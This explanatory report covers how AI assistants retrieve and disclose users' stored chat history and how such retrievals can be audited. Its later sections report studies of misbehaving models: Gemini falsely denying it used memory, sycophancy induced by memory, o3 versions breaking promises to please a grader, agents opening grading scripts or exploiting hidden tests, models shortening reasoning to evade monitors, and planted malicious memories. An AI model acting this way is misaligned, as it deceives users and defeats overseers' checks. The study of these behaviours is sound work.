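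Some readers took the text at face value, as evidence of concealment. The denial was false, and the motive stated in the reasoning was a rule against disclosure. One commenter blamed conflicting instructions, saying that Google supplies the memory with the conversation, so it influences the answer, but also tells the model not to reveal it.

Others thought Gemini had misapplied a style instruction. Google presumably wouldn't want advice about dog food to begin with "according to your user_context, you have a husky", so it might forbid any mention of that internal label. The model could then interpret the rule as a ban on admitting that the information exists. Even if the rule made an exception for users who bring up the stored context, Jancar's question might not have qualified, because it was only about the previous reply.

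Another commenter posted what seemed to be Gemini's hidden context, which supports this reading to some extent. It included raw messages that the model was not to quote or use to justify a reply, and vetted facts that it could use if the user asked for background or mentioned the stored context. It also included prohibited facts, some about mental health crises, with instructions to leave them out. The commenter couldn't reproduce the output and acknowledged that parts of it might be invented. If the output is genuine, Google was trying to spare users awkward remarks but still giving the model the sensitive text.

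The reasoning text may also be a poor guide to what happened. One commenter had asked Gemini about a rabbit on the lawn and found that the reasoning described the animal's interest in "my lawn", as if the lawn belonged to the model. Another suggested that the software may have removed the earlier reasoning from the context by the time Jancar asked, so the model couldn't report what it had used. That could produce a false denial without any rule against disclosure, but it explains less well why the reasoning mentions a source that must stay secret.

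A misapplied style instruction seems the most likely cause, since it would explain both the reasoning and the denial, but one conversation isn't enough to confirm it. One commenter called for a candid explanation, but the discussion contains no reply from Google.

Whatever the cause, the assistant's self-report failed when the user needed it. A company can reasonably tell an assistant not to recite memories unprompted, but the instruction needs a clear exception for users who ask how the assistant knew something. Showing tool calls probably wouldn't have helped Jancar, because the posted text suggests that software preloads the memory into every conversation. A source panel generated from the access log would have helped, as long as the log covers preloading, and it wouldn't depend on how the model interprets its instructions.

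### Stored memory that users cannot see

Most assistants also have a settings page where users can see what the assistant remembers about them. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested how complete these pages are. The researchers invented two users, each with 83 personal attributes, such as health conditions, income and family relationships. Software then held ordinary conversations as these users, mentioning the attributes without asking the assistant to remember them. The study ran in June and July 2026 on free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and the companion app Replika. It involved about 3,800 sessions, including those for its other experiments.

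To isolate saved memory, they deleted the chat history and used three methods to find out what remained. They looked at the memory page, asked the assistant in general terms what it remembered, and asked it directly about each attribute. The table shows how many of the 83 attributes each method revealed.

| Assistant | Memory page | General question | Direct questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 59 |
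| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 25 |
| Copilot | 0 | 15 | 29 |
| Claude | 21 | 5 | 21 |
| Replika | 32 | 35 | 40 |

The abstract reports that visible memory reveals around 20% less than the assistants store. This is an average gap of 21.2 percentage points between the memory page and the direct questions, calculated as a share of all 83 attributes. The relative gap is much larger, because across the five assistants the pages contained 86 attributes and the direct questions revealed 174, so the pages left out about half.

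The gap varied widely between assistants, from none for Claude to 34.9 points for Copilot. Claude's page was still incomplete, listing 21 of the 26 attributes that the three methods found together. Asking a general question often revealed less than looking at the page. Claude named only 5 attributes in reply, and ChatGPT named fewer than half of those it disclosed when asked directly. Yet OpenAI and Google both suggest that users ask the assistant if they want to find out more.

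Some of the 174 attributes may have come from chats that the companies had not finished deleting. In a separate test, the researchers deleted the saved memories as well and waited 48 hours. ChatGPT still gave the correct value in 26.7% of its answers to direct questions, and Copilot in 23.8%, compared with 0.6% for Claude and none for Gemini. OpenAI warns that deletions can take time to spread through its systems and allows up to 30 days in some cases, so 48 hours may have been too short. Either way, the assistant can draw on information that the page no longer lists.

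The numbers come from two invented users with free accounts, at one point in time, and the products change often. They measure what the assistants store, not how often ChatGPT's Sources panel omits a chat. Those omissions may be connected to gaps in ChatGPT's memory summary. OpenAI says the summary leaves out some details because they come from sources it doesn't display individually. A panel can't easily link to a memory that has no entry of its own.

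### What users understand and notice

A display is useful only to people who understand what it refers to. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, about assistants' memory, with ChatGPT as the main example. Some thought memory lasted only as long as one conversation. Others thought their conversations became training data for the model. A third group, often with some technical background, described a system that selects and summarises information, which is closer to the truth. Many admitted they didn't know how it worked, and one was unsure whether a memory function existed.

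These beliefs affect how people would read a source panel. Someone who thinks memory ends with the conversation has no reason to open it. Someone who thinks chats go into training might see an old chat in the panel and worry that strangers can retrieve it too.

The participants wanted to be able to review, edit and delete memories, and to see how the assistant used them, including anything it had inferred. Mistral AI reports similar wishes from its users. Some wanted citations to the exact conversation or file, while others mainly wanted memory to stay relevant to the task.

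There seems to be no published study of how many users notice the displays that show when an assistant has consulted their history, open them, or change anything afterwards. Researchers could start by counting how often people open a display, but a low count wouldn't mean it was useless, since people may open it only when an answer looks odd. A better test would put a mistake into the stored history, such as an allergy the person doesn't have, and measure how often participants with different displays find it. The same experiment could include an irrelevant private chat to see whether anyone objects to the assistant having read it.

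### Requests for approval

If an assistant asks for approval too often, people start to approve without reading, a habit called approval fatigue. If someone has 20 conversations a week and in a quarter of them the assistant asks to search old chats, that makes 260 requests a year. Most would be harmless, and a request to search for "divorce" would look much like the rest.

Since June 2026, users have been able to choose whether ChatGPT asks before any use of connected apps, before making changes, or only before important changes. Under the last two settings, it can presumably read an email without asking. In September, OpenAI changed the default for new connections to Health, the part of ChatGPT that uses medical records and fitness data, so that ChatGPT can use this data when relevant without asking each time. OpenAI explained that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen to allow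 this. ChatGPT still asks before a sensitive action, such as emailing a training plan to a running partner.

That figure is the closest thing to published evidence on how people respond to such requests. It fits approval fatigue and trust equally well, because people who connect their medical records to a chatbot probably want it to read them. Up to 30% had not made that choice, and new users who feel the same way now have to find the setting. OpenAI doesn't report how often users refused a request, which would be better evidence of whether they read the requests.

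A limit that the user sets once avoids repeated requests. With ChatGPT's project-only memory, for example, chats in a project can draw on one another but not on anything outside it. Willison (2025), who had asked for control over old chats "on as fine-grained a level as possible without it being frustrating to use", welcomed this feature in *ChatGPT release notes*. But people can't always predict where a fact will matter. If a user who can't eat wheat keeps all health questions in one project, the assistant may suggest wheat pasta when they plan dinner in another.

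When the user already knows the missing fact, as with the dinner, asking for it interrupts them about as much as asking permission to search, and makes the search unnecessary. Asking permission makes more sense when the user can't easily supply the information, for instance because it is somewhere in a long discussion of test results.

### Other people who can see the screen

Anyone who can see the user's screen can also read a notice meant for the user. If the interface displays "Searching past chats for divorce" while the user and a friend are planning a dinner, the notice may do more harm than the search. OpenAI leaves memory sources out of shared chats, so a friend who opens a link to the chat doesn't see them.

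The reply itself may still contain the personal fact. In OpenAI's example of better personalisation, a user asks for a new tea place and the reply begins, "Since you already hit Asha Tea House pretty often". This is harmless and serves as a kind of disclosure, because the user can tell what the assistant drew on. A reply such as "Since you have coeliac disease and have just lost your job, here is a cheap menu without gluten" would be equally transparent, but few people would want a guest to read it. The problem is worse when the assistant speaks, because everyone in the room hears the reply.

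Since October 2026, ChatGPT users have been able to lock a chat, which removes it from the regular history and search and requires a PIN or the device's unlocking method to open it. But locking a chat doesn't erase what ChatGPT had already retained from it. If someone locks a chat about their divorce so that their children don't find it, a later reply on the family computer could still allude to the divorce.

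ChatGPT's memory summary also has a control labelled "Don't mention this again", which reduces future references to a fact without deleting its source. The person with coeliac disease might want a gluten-free menu that doesn't mention the diagnosis. But OpenAI's explanation leaves it unclear whether ChatGPT may still act on the fact. If it may, fewer replies will mention the fact, but users will also find it harder to notice when it has influenced one.

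As a compromise, the assistant could show a short notice, such as "This menu takes your history into account", and show the query, the chats it read and the reason for the search only when the notice is tapped. A guest would learn very little from the notice, but the user would know there was something to check.

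## How a retrieval decision can be audited

A user who taps such a notice may learn that the assistant read a chat about their divorce, but not whether it should have. An auditor has to determine whether the rules permitted the retrieval, whether the task needed it, and whether it changed the answer. In the sample log entry, the model searched old chats for "health" under a default setting. It read excerpt A, about bread and coeliac disease, and excerpt B, about sleeping badly after the divorce. The search may have followed every rule and still retrieved more than the task needed, and excerpt B may have had no effect on the menu.

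### Checking the trace against the rules

To check whether a retrieval was permitted, an auditor compares the trace with the rules in force at the time. Software can check some of these rules without human help. For Claude, it could check whether search was on, whether a chat inside a project drew only on that project, and whether any excerpt came from an incognito chat. These checks need the settings and chat IDs, but not the text of the chats.

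Other rules require the auditor's judgement. For example, the dinner search follows one instruction in the transcribed Claude prompt but breaks another. Counting this as a violation by the model would be unfair, so the auditor should report the conflict to whoever writes the instructions.

The auditor also needs to check the stored items. Ding and colleagues suggest asking what authorises an item to influence an action, which users, tasks and periods it applies to, and where it came from. They also argue that deleting an item should delete everything derived from it. By that standard, if the user deletes the chat about bread, the saved memory that they avoid gluten should be deleted too. Anthropic's rules allow that memory to remain, so the auditor has to decide which standard to apply.

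A language model can apply rules written in ordinary language, but it makes mistakes. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) used one to decide which facts a system could store in *HEAMS*, a set of tests for agents' memory systems. There were 96 facts and 12 user rules. Each rule prohibited one category, such as health, so every fact was forbidden under one rule and allowed under the other eleven. The model blocked 81 of the 96 forbidden cases, but also 164 of the 1,056 allowed ones. It rejected health facts in half the cases where the user's rule prohibited something else, so it seems to have reacted partly to how sensitive a fact looked. A model auditing retrievals might make the same mistake and flag the coeliac excerpt just because it is medical.

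### Comparing the retrieval with the task

*PrivacyPeek* sets the minimum scope itself, but the auditor of a real conversation has to work it out, preferably before seeing what the model read. An auditor who already knows that the search found coeliac disease will easily conclude that the search was necessary. The auditor could instead start by reading only the user's message, list the facts a proper menu requires, and then compare the excerpts with that list. The list would include food restrictions, so excerpt A is within scope and excerpt B is not.

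The auditor should judge the query separately from the results, since the model wrote it before seeing them. Suppose the model searched for "health" when "food restrictions" would have been narrower, and the search returned an excerpt about the user's divorce. To find out whether the broader query was the cause, the auditor can run the narrower one on the history as it stood at the time. If the narrower query also returns the divorce excerpt, the search tool is at fault.

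Software can make a first attempt at this comparison. Goel and colleagues tested a language model that examined each retrieved memory and withheld sensitive information unless the task clearly needed it. Across 729 tasks in which an agent wrote a message to someone, the share of messages that revealed something inappropriate fell from 57.61% to 31.82%, and the share that a judge rated helpful fell from 74.90% to 70.10%. An auditor could run the same check afterwards, but it would probably miss many cases.

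### Replaying the request

Neither method shows whether the divorce excerpt affected the menu. To test that, the auditor can run the same request with and without the excerpt and compare the answers, which is called *counterfactual replay*. The auditor has to run each version several times, because a model's answers to the same request vary.

For the dinner, the auditor could proceed as follows:

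1. Restore the context from just before the answer, with the same model and instructions. Switch off the search tool, so that the model can't fetch the missing text again.
2. Decide in advance what to count. Here it is whether the menu is gluten-free and whether it suggests decaffeinated coffee, which a chat about sleeping badly might prompt.
3. Generate 20 answers with both excerpts, 20 without A, 20 without B, and 20 with neither.

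The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Excerpts in the context | Gluten-free menus | Menus with decaffeinated coffee |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 19 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| B only | 2 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| A only | 19 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Neither | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

Excerpt A clearly made the menus gluten-free. Excerpt B's effect is uncertain, because chance alone would produce a gap as wide as 6 against 1 about 9% of the time. If 100 runs of each version gave 30 against 5, there would be little doubt that excerpt B had an effect.

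The last row matters more when two items contain the same fact. Suppose the context also included a saved memory that the user avoids gluten. Removing either item alone would leave the menu gluten-free, so the auditor might wrongly conclude that neither influenced it. Removing both would reveal the effect.

Deleting an excerpt also shortens the context, which may change the answer. A careful auditor would replace excerpt B with a harmless one of similar length. To test the decision to search rather than one excerpt, the auditor should remove both the tool call and its results. Otherwise the context would still include a search that found nothing, and the model might answer as if the user could eat anything.

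A replay also needs a baseline, as a deletion test by Goel and colleagues shows. They asked the same question before and after a user asked for a fact to be deleted. An agent with no memory left the fact out of its second answer in 94 of 100 cases because it had never known it. They therefore gave credit only if the first answer was correct, which reduced that agent's score to zero. The best memory system scored 47. Similarly, a gluten-free menu is little evidence that excerpt A influenced the model unless the model usually suggests wheat without it.

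Another of their tests lacked such a control. They planted malicious memories and counted how often the agent's answers followed them. In 60 of the 360 attacks, the question repeated the planted instruction, so the agent might have been following the question instead of the memory.

Even when the auditor does it well, replay only estimates what an excerpt tends to do. It can't prove what the excerpt did in the answer the user received. Replay is impossible if the company has retired the model or the user has deleted the chat. It also doesn't establish whether using an excerpt was a fault. Excerpt A changed the menu, as it should have, and excerpt B would have been outside the minimum scope even if it had changed nothing.

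### A separate audit of each memory

Having a model read the conversation and judge what each item did takes fewer resources. *MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides such a check for programmers who work with AI coding agents. The memories are mostly working rules, such as storing prices in whole cents. After the agent finishes a task, MemoSync starts a separate branch of the conversation, where a model reviews the full exchange and gives each memory one of four verdicts.

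| Verdict | Meaning | Equivalent in the dinner example |
|---|---|---|
| Violated | The agent did not follow the memory | The menu includes wheat pasta despite excerpt A |
| Shaped | The memory changed what the agent did | The menu avoids gluten because of excerpt A |
| Not applicable | Nothing in the task required the memory | Excerpt B, about the divorce |
| No visible effect | The audit finds no sign of the memory in the result | The user asked for risotto, which is usually gluten-free anyway |

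MemoSync labels a verdict "self-reported" if it rests on the agent's own citations and "audit-found" if it comes from the separate audit. In one example, an agent charges a test order of $12.50 and enters the amount as 12.5, although a stored rule requires it in cents, as 1250. The audit marks the rule as violated, and the verdict is labeled "audit-found".

For chat history, a "not applicable" label would be a useful sign of over-retrieval. A "shaped" label is weaker evidence than a replay, because the auditing model infers the cause from reading the conversation. The audit also runs in the same agent software and shares the conversation's context, so it may repeat the agent's mistakes.

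Researchers compared MemoSync with automatic memory and a shared text file in a study of 132 people, who each worked on two web applications. After every session, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far the agent had applied each memory, and a language model rated the same thing based on the code. Among the 123 participants with usable data, the average gap between the two ratings was 0.19 with MemoSync, 0.42 with automatic memory and 0.38 with the text file.

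These gaps are all fairly small, and the audit may account for only part of them, because MemoSync also let participants choose the memories beforehand and see citations as the agent worked. The model that rated the code matched human judgements on 97.5% of a sample of 200 items, but that figure doesn't apply to the audit that issues the four verdicts.

### Asking the assistant what it remembers

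Before building MemoSync, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 12 programmers. Seven had asked their agent to repeat what it remembered so they could check its memory. *HEAMS* tested how well this works, using 320 questions about what an agent's memory contained. The agent had to inspect its memory with its tools before answering. A second language model then graded each answer on completeness, correct sources and irrelevant disclosures, among other things.

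The five memory systems had average scores of 65.90% to 84.00%, but only 34.69–58.44% of their answers fully met every criterion. The averages are less impressive than they look because an agent with no memory scored 35.21%, largely by correctly reporting that it had nothing and by disclosing nothing irrelevant. Goel and colleagues had not checked the marking model against human judgements.

Forty of the questions were about something the memory did not contain. With each of the five systems, the agent answered 39 of them correctly. This suggests that agents rarely invent memories on request, but it doesn't make their denials trustworthy, because they also left out memories they did have. They did so fairly often, passing only 53–72% of the checks on completeness.

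The agents did worse at attributing facts to their sources. The best did so correctly in 57% of checks and the worst in 1%. They also failed 14–25% of the checks on leaving out unrelated memories, though some of those failures were answers that missed the question. A user who asks what the assistant knows about their diet could therefore be shown unrelated memories, possibly in front of a guest.

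All these questions were about what the memory held. An agent could answer them all correctly and still misreport which memories it had used for a particular menu.

### Why a larger store can be harder to audit

An auditor could instead read the stored history directly, but there may be too much of it. *MEMAUDIT* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) created 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden facts such as skills, past events and preferences. An agent helped each user with 31 ordinary tasks, which gave the user a reason to mention the facts but did not name them. A language model then tried to reconstruct each fact, once from everything the agent had stored and once from only the five items that the memory system's own search returned. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction.

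| Memory system | Items stored | Average characters per item | Score, full store | Score, five items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem (linked notes) | 109 | 429 | 0.611 | 0.540 |
| Complete transcript | 155 | 686 | 0.624 | 0.503 |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 204 | 205 | 0.613 | 0.473 |
| Mem-T (trained to manage its memory) | 471 | 1,015 | 0.130 | 0.465 |

Mem-T's store held about 478,000 characters, four and a half times as many as the next largest. It did not fit in the reading model's context, and the model scored far below what it achieved with five items. A model with a larger context, or one that read the store in parts, might have scored much higher. The low score therefore reflects how hard the store was to read and doesn't mean that the facts were missing.

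With the other three systems, the full store revealed more than the search did. An auditor who relies on the product's own search could wrongly conclude that a fact isn't stored. If a user with coeliac disease complains about wheat pasta, the auditor should first find out whether the history mentions the disease, then whether a reasonable query would return it, and only then whether the model should have searched.

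Single past events were the hardest to find. Search scored 0.23–0.35 on them, compared with 0.72–0.74 on preferences about how the assistant should help. A diagnosis that the user mentioned once is probably closer to an event than to a preference. The agents completed about 99.9% of their tasks with or without memory, so their success rate did not reflect these differences.

### Stated reasons as evidence

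The log also contains the model's stated reason, "Check for dietary needs". This is plausible and quick to read, but the model may have searched for another reason. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reports that when hints were added to questions, models that used a hint to reach their answer did not always mention it in their written reasoning.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways in which a model's written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, can misrepresent what the model did. The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification. It may need to write the text to reach the answer, even though the words don't reflect the computation. It may also hide information in its choice of words.

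Each problem needs its own test. Researchers can check whether the reasoning mentions something known to have influenced the answer, alter the reasoning to see whether performance drops, or reword it to see whether the exact wording matters. A replay makes the first test possible for chat search. If excerpt B changes the menu but the reasoning never mentions sleep or the divorce, the reasoning is incomplete.

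Written reasoning has recently become harder to rely on. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. According to Gizmodo, the company also found in tests that Astra could shorten its reasoning disproportionately when told about a monitor. OpenAI based its findings largely on tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and it found no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text. It still concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

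Other companies' results are mixed. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning remained legible and informative. Anthropic's internal tests suggest that unfaithful reasoning is becoming less common in its more powerful models. None of this work covered the reasons models give for searching old chats.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes between faithfulness, which means that the reasoning reflects the model's computation, and monitorability, which means that someone reading the reasoning can detect bad behaviour. An incomplete explanation can still help an auditor. If the model writes that it will look up the user's divorce to sound more caring, that is a strong reason to investigate, even if other factors also led to the search.

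An innocent stated reason is weak evidence of why a model searched a user's history, because the model can write "Check for dietary needs" whatever led it to search. The auditor should compare the stated reason with the search query, which the software records. This reason fits a search for "health" reasonably well, but not one for "divorce". Finding out whether the model had a hidden aim takes further tests.

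Outsiders often can't read the full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that in May 2026 OpenAI gave developers summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the full text. Anthropic could return the full text or a summary, but some of its models, including Fable, omitted the reasoning by default. Even if the full reasoning includes a detail about the divorce, a summary could leave it out.

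A company can test whether an assistant's stated reasons for searching a user's chats are worth keeping. Davies and Bearman recommend comparing monitors given only a model's actions with monitors also given its reasoning. If reviewers judge a sample of chat searches equally well without the stated reasons, the company has little justification for storing those reasons, which may contain private details.

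### False alarms among a million retrievals

Any method that works on one conversation becomes harder to use on a million. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000,000 retrievals and 0.5% of them, or 5,000, are improper. A detector catches 90% of the improper ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Proper | 19,900 | 975,100 | 995,000 |
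| Total | 24,400 | 975,600 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 18% of the flags are correct. Checking them all by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. Replaying each flagged request 40 times would require 976,000 more answers.

Catching more of the improper retrievals would barely change the share of flags that are correct. With a detector that caught 99% of them, about 20% of flags would be correct. Reducing the share of proper retrievals that are wrongly flagged from 2% to 0.2% would instead raise the figure to 69%. A second detector could help by rechecking the flags, but less if it is a similar model that makes similar mistakes.

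The storage check in *HEAMS* had the same problem. Only a third of the 245 facts it blocked were forbidden, even though forbidden cases made up 8.3% of the total, far more than in this example.

A company needs to review random samples of retrievals as well as the ones its detector flags. A random sample of 2,000 retrievals would contain about ten improper ones, which is enough for a rough estimate, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24% to 0.92%. Improper retrievals that the detector missed are harder to find, because a sample of 2,000 unflagged retrievals would contain only about one. The company could sample riskier groups more heavily, such as searches for health terms after messages that don't refer to the past, and correct for this when it estimates the overall rate. The sample should also include conversations in which the assistant didn't search, so that reviewers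 can find cases where it should have.

### Who should audit, and what they should read

Users are in the best position to judge whether a retrieval was needed. If an assistant looks up a user's job loss while helping to plan a dinner, only the user knows whether money has been tight since. Users can also read their own chats without intruding on anyone. Zhang and colleagues found that people will do some of this work if the software makes it easy. MemoSync users made about 70 checks each over four sessions, compared with 7 to 9 in the other groups, and did not report a higher workload. But a programmer whose code depends on a retrieved memory has more reason to check it than someone who wants a recipe. Users also see only their own history, so they can't tell whether the same fault affects thousands of others.

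The company can see the pattern and has the logs and old model versions needed for a replay. It also has an incentive to find few faults, especially if searching old chats makes its product more attractive.

An outside auditor is more independent but depends on the company for access. Davies and Bearman recommend auditors who work inside AI companies, or an independent verification organisation, because most published results on monitorability come from the developers' own private tests. They cite a pilot in which companies gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, access to internal models and their raw reasoning under agreed terms. That pilot concerned the risks of the models themselves. An audit of chat searches would also need terms that protect the users whose chats are searched.

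Auditors can do much of their work without reading private chats. They can check permissions using settings and chat numbers. For a replay, software can count the gluten-free menus and give the auditor only the totals. The replay still sends the private text through the model again, so it needs its own log entry. If a user complains, the company can ask the user which excerpts an auditor may open.

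Auditors could avoid reading private chats by using simulated users like those in *MEMAUDIT*. A company could invent users with coeliac disease, a recent divorce or neither, give each a long chat history, and ask the assistant to plan their dinners. Outside auditors could then read every query, excerpt and answer, and repeat the test whenever the company changes the model or its instructions.

Such a test can't measure how often over-retrieval happens to real users, whose histories and requests are less tidy. To estimate that, the company could ask a random sample of users for permission to review a few retrievals from their histories. People with the most sensitive histories might be the most likely to refuse, in which case the sample would underestimate the problem.

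## Whether models retrieve strategically

An auditor can often establish that a retrieval was unnecessary, but can rarely tell from a single trace why the model made it. Researchers have to compare many conversations to distinguish strategic retrievals, which serve some aim other than the user's task, from merely clumsy ones.

### A test based on incentives

The test for strategic retrieval is to hold the value of the information to the task fixed, vary an incentive, and see whether the chance of a search changes. In symbols, it compares

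P(retrieve | relevance, incentive) with P(retrieve | relevance, no incentive),

where P is a probability and the bar means "given". "Retrieve" can stand for any search of the stored history or for one kind, such as a search for the user's opinions. If the probabilities differ in either direction, something besides relevance is affecting the choice. A lower probability with the incentive would mean that the model avoids searching.

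Suppose a user asks whether a proposed tax is a good idea, and their old chats reveal their politics. The model doesn't need to know the user's politics to answer well. If it searched for the user's political views in 5% of such conversations, but in 15% when its context included the fact that the user would rate the answer, relevance couldn't explain the increase, because the question is the same.

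Three ordinary explanations predict no difference between the two probabilities. A habit learned in training, such as searching before most answers, would raise both equally, as would a standing instruction to search whenever old chats might help. Errors such as badly worded queries should be about as common with the incentive as without it.

The incentive must not change the task. A user who writes "keep it cheap, I've just lost my job" makes cost relevant to the menu. An incentive can also act as an instruction. For example, a notice that the user will rate the answer for its personal touch is practically a request to search the user's history.

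Even a clear difference wouldn't prove that the model has a plan, because training might have led it to associate the word "rating" with searching. The test shows only that the model's choice depends on an incentive. That is still worth knowing because users don't expect incentives to affect the choice.

### Four possible aims

A model could retrieve strategically for several aims, and each would produce a different pattern of searches. A *grader* is a program or person that scores a model's answers in training or testing.

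| Aim | Incentive to vary | Predicted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasing the user | Whether the user will rate the answer | More searches for the user's opinions before a disputed question |
| Pleasing a grader | What the model believes the grader rewards | More searches of the kind the grader rewards, or searches for information about the grader |
| Avoiding inconvenient facts | Whether finding a fact would create duties or block the task | Fewer searches where such a fact is likely |
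| Recognising a test | How artificial the conversation looks | Searches for signs that the user is real, unrelated to the request |

Reviewers would need new categories to record strategic reasons for retrieval. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) classifies the reasons agents open records of their own past runs. Its triggers include a failed action, an open question and a routine check, all of which arise from the task. If an assistant looked up a user's politics before answering a question about tax, the search would fit none of these well.

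No published experiment seems to apply the incentive test to a memory tool or a user's chat history. The closest measurement comes from *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), which let agents decide whether, when and with what query to search their memory. Agents with the more advanced memory systems searched at least once in 57.3% of sessions on average. An incentive could therefore raise or lower that rate, but the benchmark didn't include one. The remaining evidence comes from models that were given a user's history rather than retrieving it, or from agents that searched documents and files.

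### Searching to please the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. A sycophantic model needs access to a user's opinions to echo them, and stored history can provide that access.

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 students, about 90 messages each. They asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts in which readers of an online forum had judged the asker to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the asker was at fault in any way.

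Adding a short memory profile of the student raised the rate of sycophantic replies by about 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 30% without any history), 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 (from 36%) and 16 points for GPT 4.1 Mini (from 73%). GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

The personal details may not have caused all of the increase. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply. The students' full conversations contained more detail but raised the three rates by only 12, 2 and 4 points. Unrelated conversations with no information about the student raised Gemini's rate by 9 points, almost as much as the student's own conversations did.

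In another part of the study, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explained political topics, and the students rated how well each explanation matched their views. Supplying the history made no significant difference by itself, but when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, the match was closer by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. A model therefore needs to know a user's opinions to mirror them, which is a possible motive for searching old chats. Because the researchers supplied the history, the study can't show whether a model would search for it on its own.

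Other tests also begin after retrieval. *PersistBench* (2026) found that models repeat the bias in strongly worded memories even when the question is objective and the user applies no pressure. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) calls this *memory-induced sycophancy* and includes cases where a model treats an old opinion as evidence.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, let agents choose their own searches. They wrote small collections of documents about fictional people and asked questions such as who wrote a particular book of tables. The agents could make up to eight tool calls to search and open documents. In some runs, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it.

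That suggestion made GPT-5.6 Luna's searches find evidence for the right answer 55.5 points less often and GPT-5.6 Sol's 41 points less often, and the accuracy of both models fell by more than 40 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable change. Claude Haiku 4.5 found the evidence as often as before, but its accuracy fell by 15 points, so a user's belief can also affect what a model does after retrieval.

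This result meets half of the test, since the question and documents stayed the same and the retrievals changed. But a user's stated belief isn't clearly an incentive to please. The user had asked the agent to check a name, so searching for that name was a sensible way to comply. The search tool also matched keywords, so a query that repeated the wrong name brought up documents containing it. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that they can't separate a preference for the user's answer from the effect of this repetition.

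The same thing could happen in chat search even without sycophancy. If a user with coeliac disease writes "I think dairy is upsetting my stomach", the model may search for "dairy" and miss an old chat about bread.

### Searching to please a grader

A model trained on a grader's scores may learn to do whatever the grader rewards, even where the developer intended something else. This is hard to detect because graders mostly reward what developers intend.

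Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. Both copies then received a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by using it.

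The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

This experiment has the same design as the incentive test, but it measures promise-breaking instead of searching. The task was the same in both columns, and the gap between them grew from 16 to 78 points during training. This is strong evidence that a grader's preferences can steer a model's choices, though it comes from coding tasks and from versions of o3 that OpenAI never released.

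The study also reports that early and late versions of o3 searched for the grader, for example by opening the script that scored their work, in up to a third of samples on tests of reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues also cite a finding by METR, a non-profit evaluator, that the released model GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

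Opening a grading script is probably the clearest known case of a model fetching information for a purpose its developers didn't intend. But the rate at which models open these scripts doesn't alone show how often they would do so with no score at stake, and a script that determines whether code passes is arguably relevant to a coding task.

A user's chat history rarely contains a grading script, but a model could still search it strategically. If graders preferred answers with a personal detail, the model could learn to look for one whether or not the request called for it. This would look like ordinary over-retrieval until someone varied the graders' preference and checked whether the searches changed.

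### Avoiding inconvenient facts

People sometimes prefer not to know something. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) cites economic experiments in which participants used uncertainty as an excuse for selfish choices. An assistant might similarly avoid searching the user's history for health conditions if finding one would oblige it to refuse a request.

Tafveez asked four models whether to launch a system, such as medical software, and let them inspect safety evidence first. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. One experiment with 50 scenarios varied the consequences of inspecting while keeping the likelihood and severity of a problem fixed. The table shows how often each model inspected.

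| Consequence of inspecting | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A duty to fix any problem, with possible delay or cancellation | 100% | 40% | 100% | 90% |
| A cost of 60 points | 33% | 18% | 72% | 32% |

When Tafveez kept the duty but removed the threat of cancelling the launch, o3's inspection rate recovered to 86% and Sonnet's to 96%, so the threat mattered more than the duty. When inspecting deducted 60 points, adding the duty without the threat raised GPT-5.5's rate from 33% to 47% and Opus's from 72% to 92%. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the models preferred not to know.

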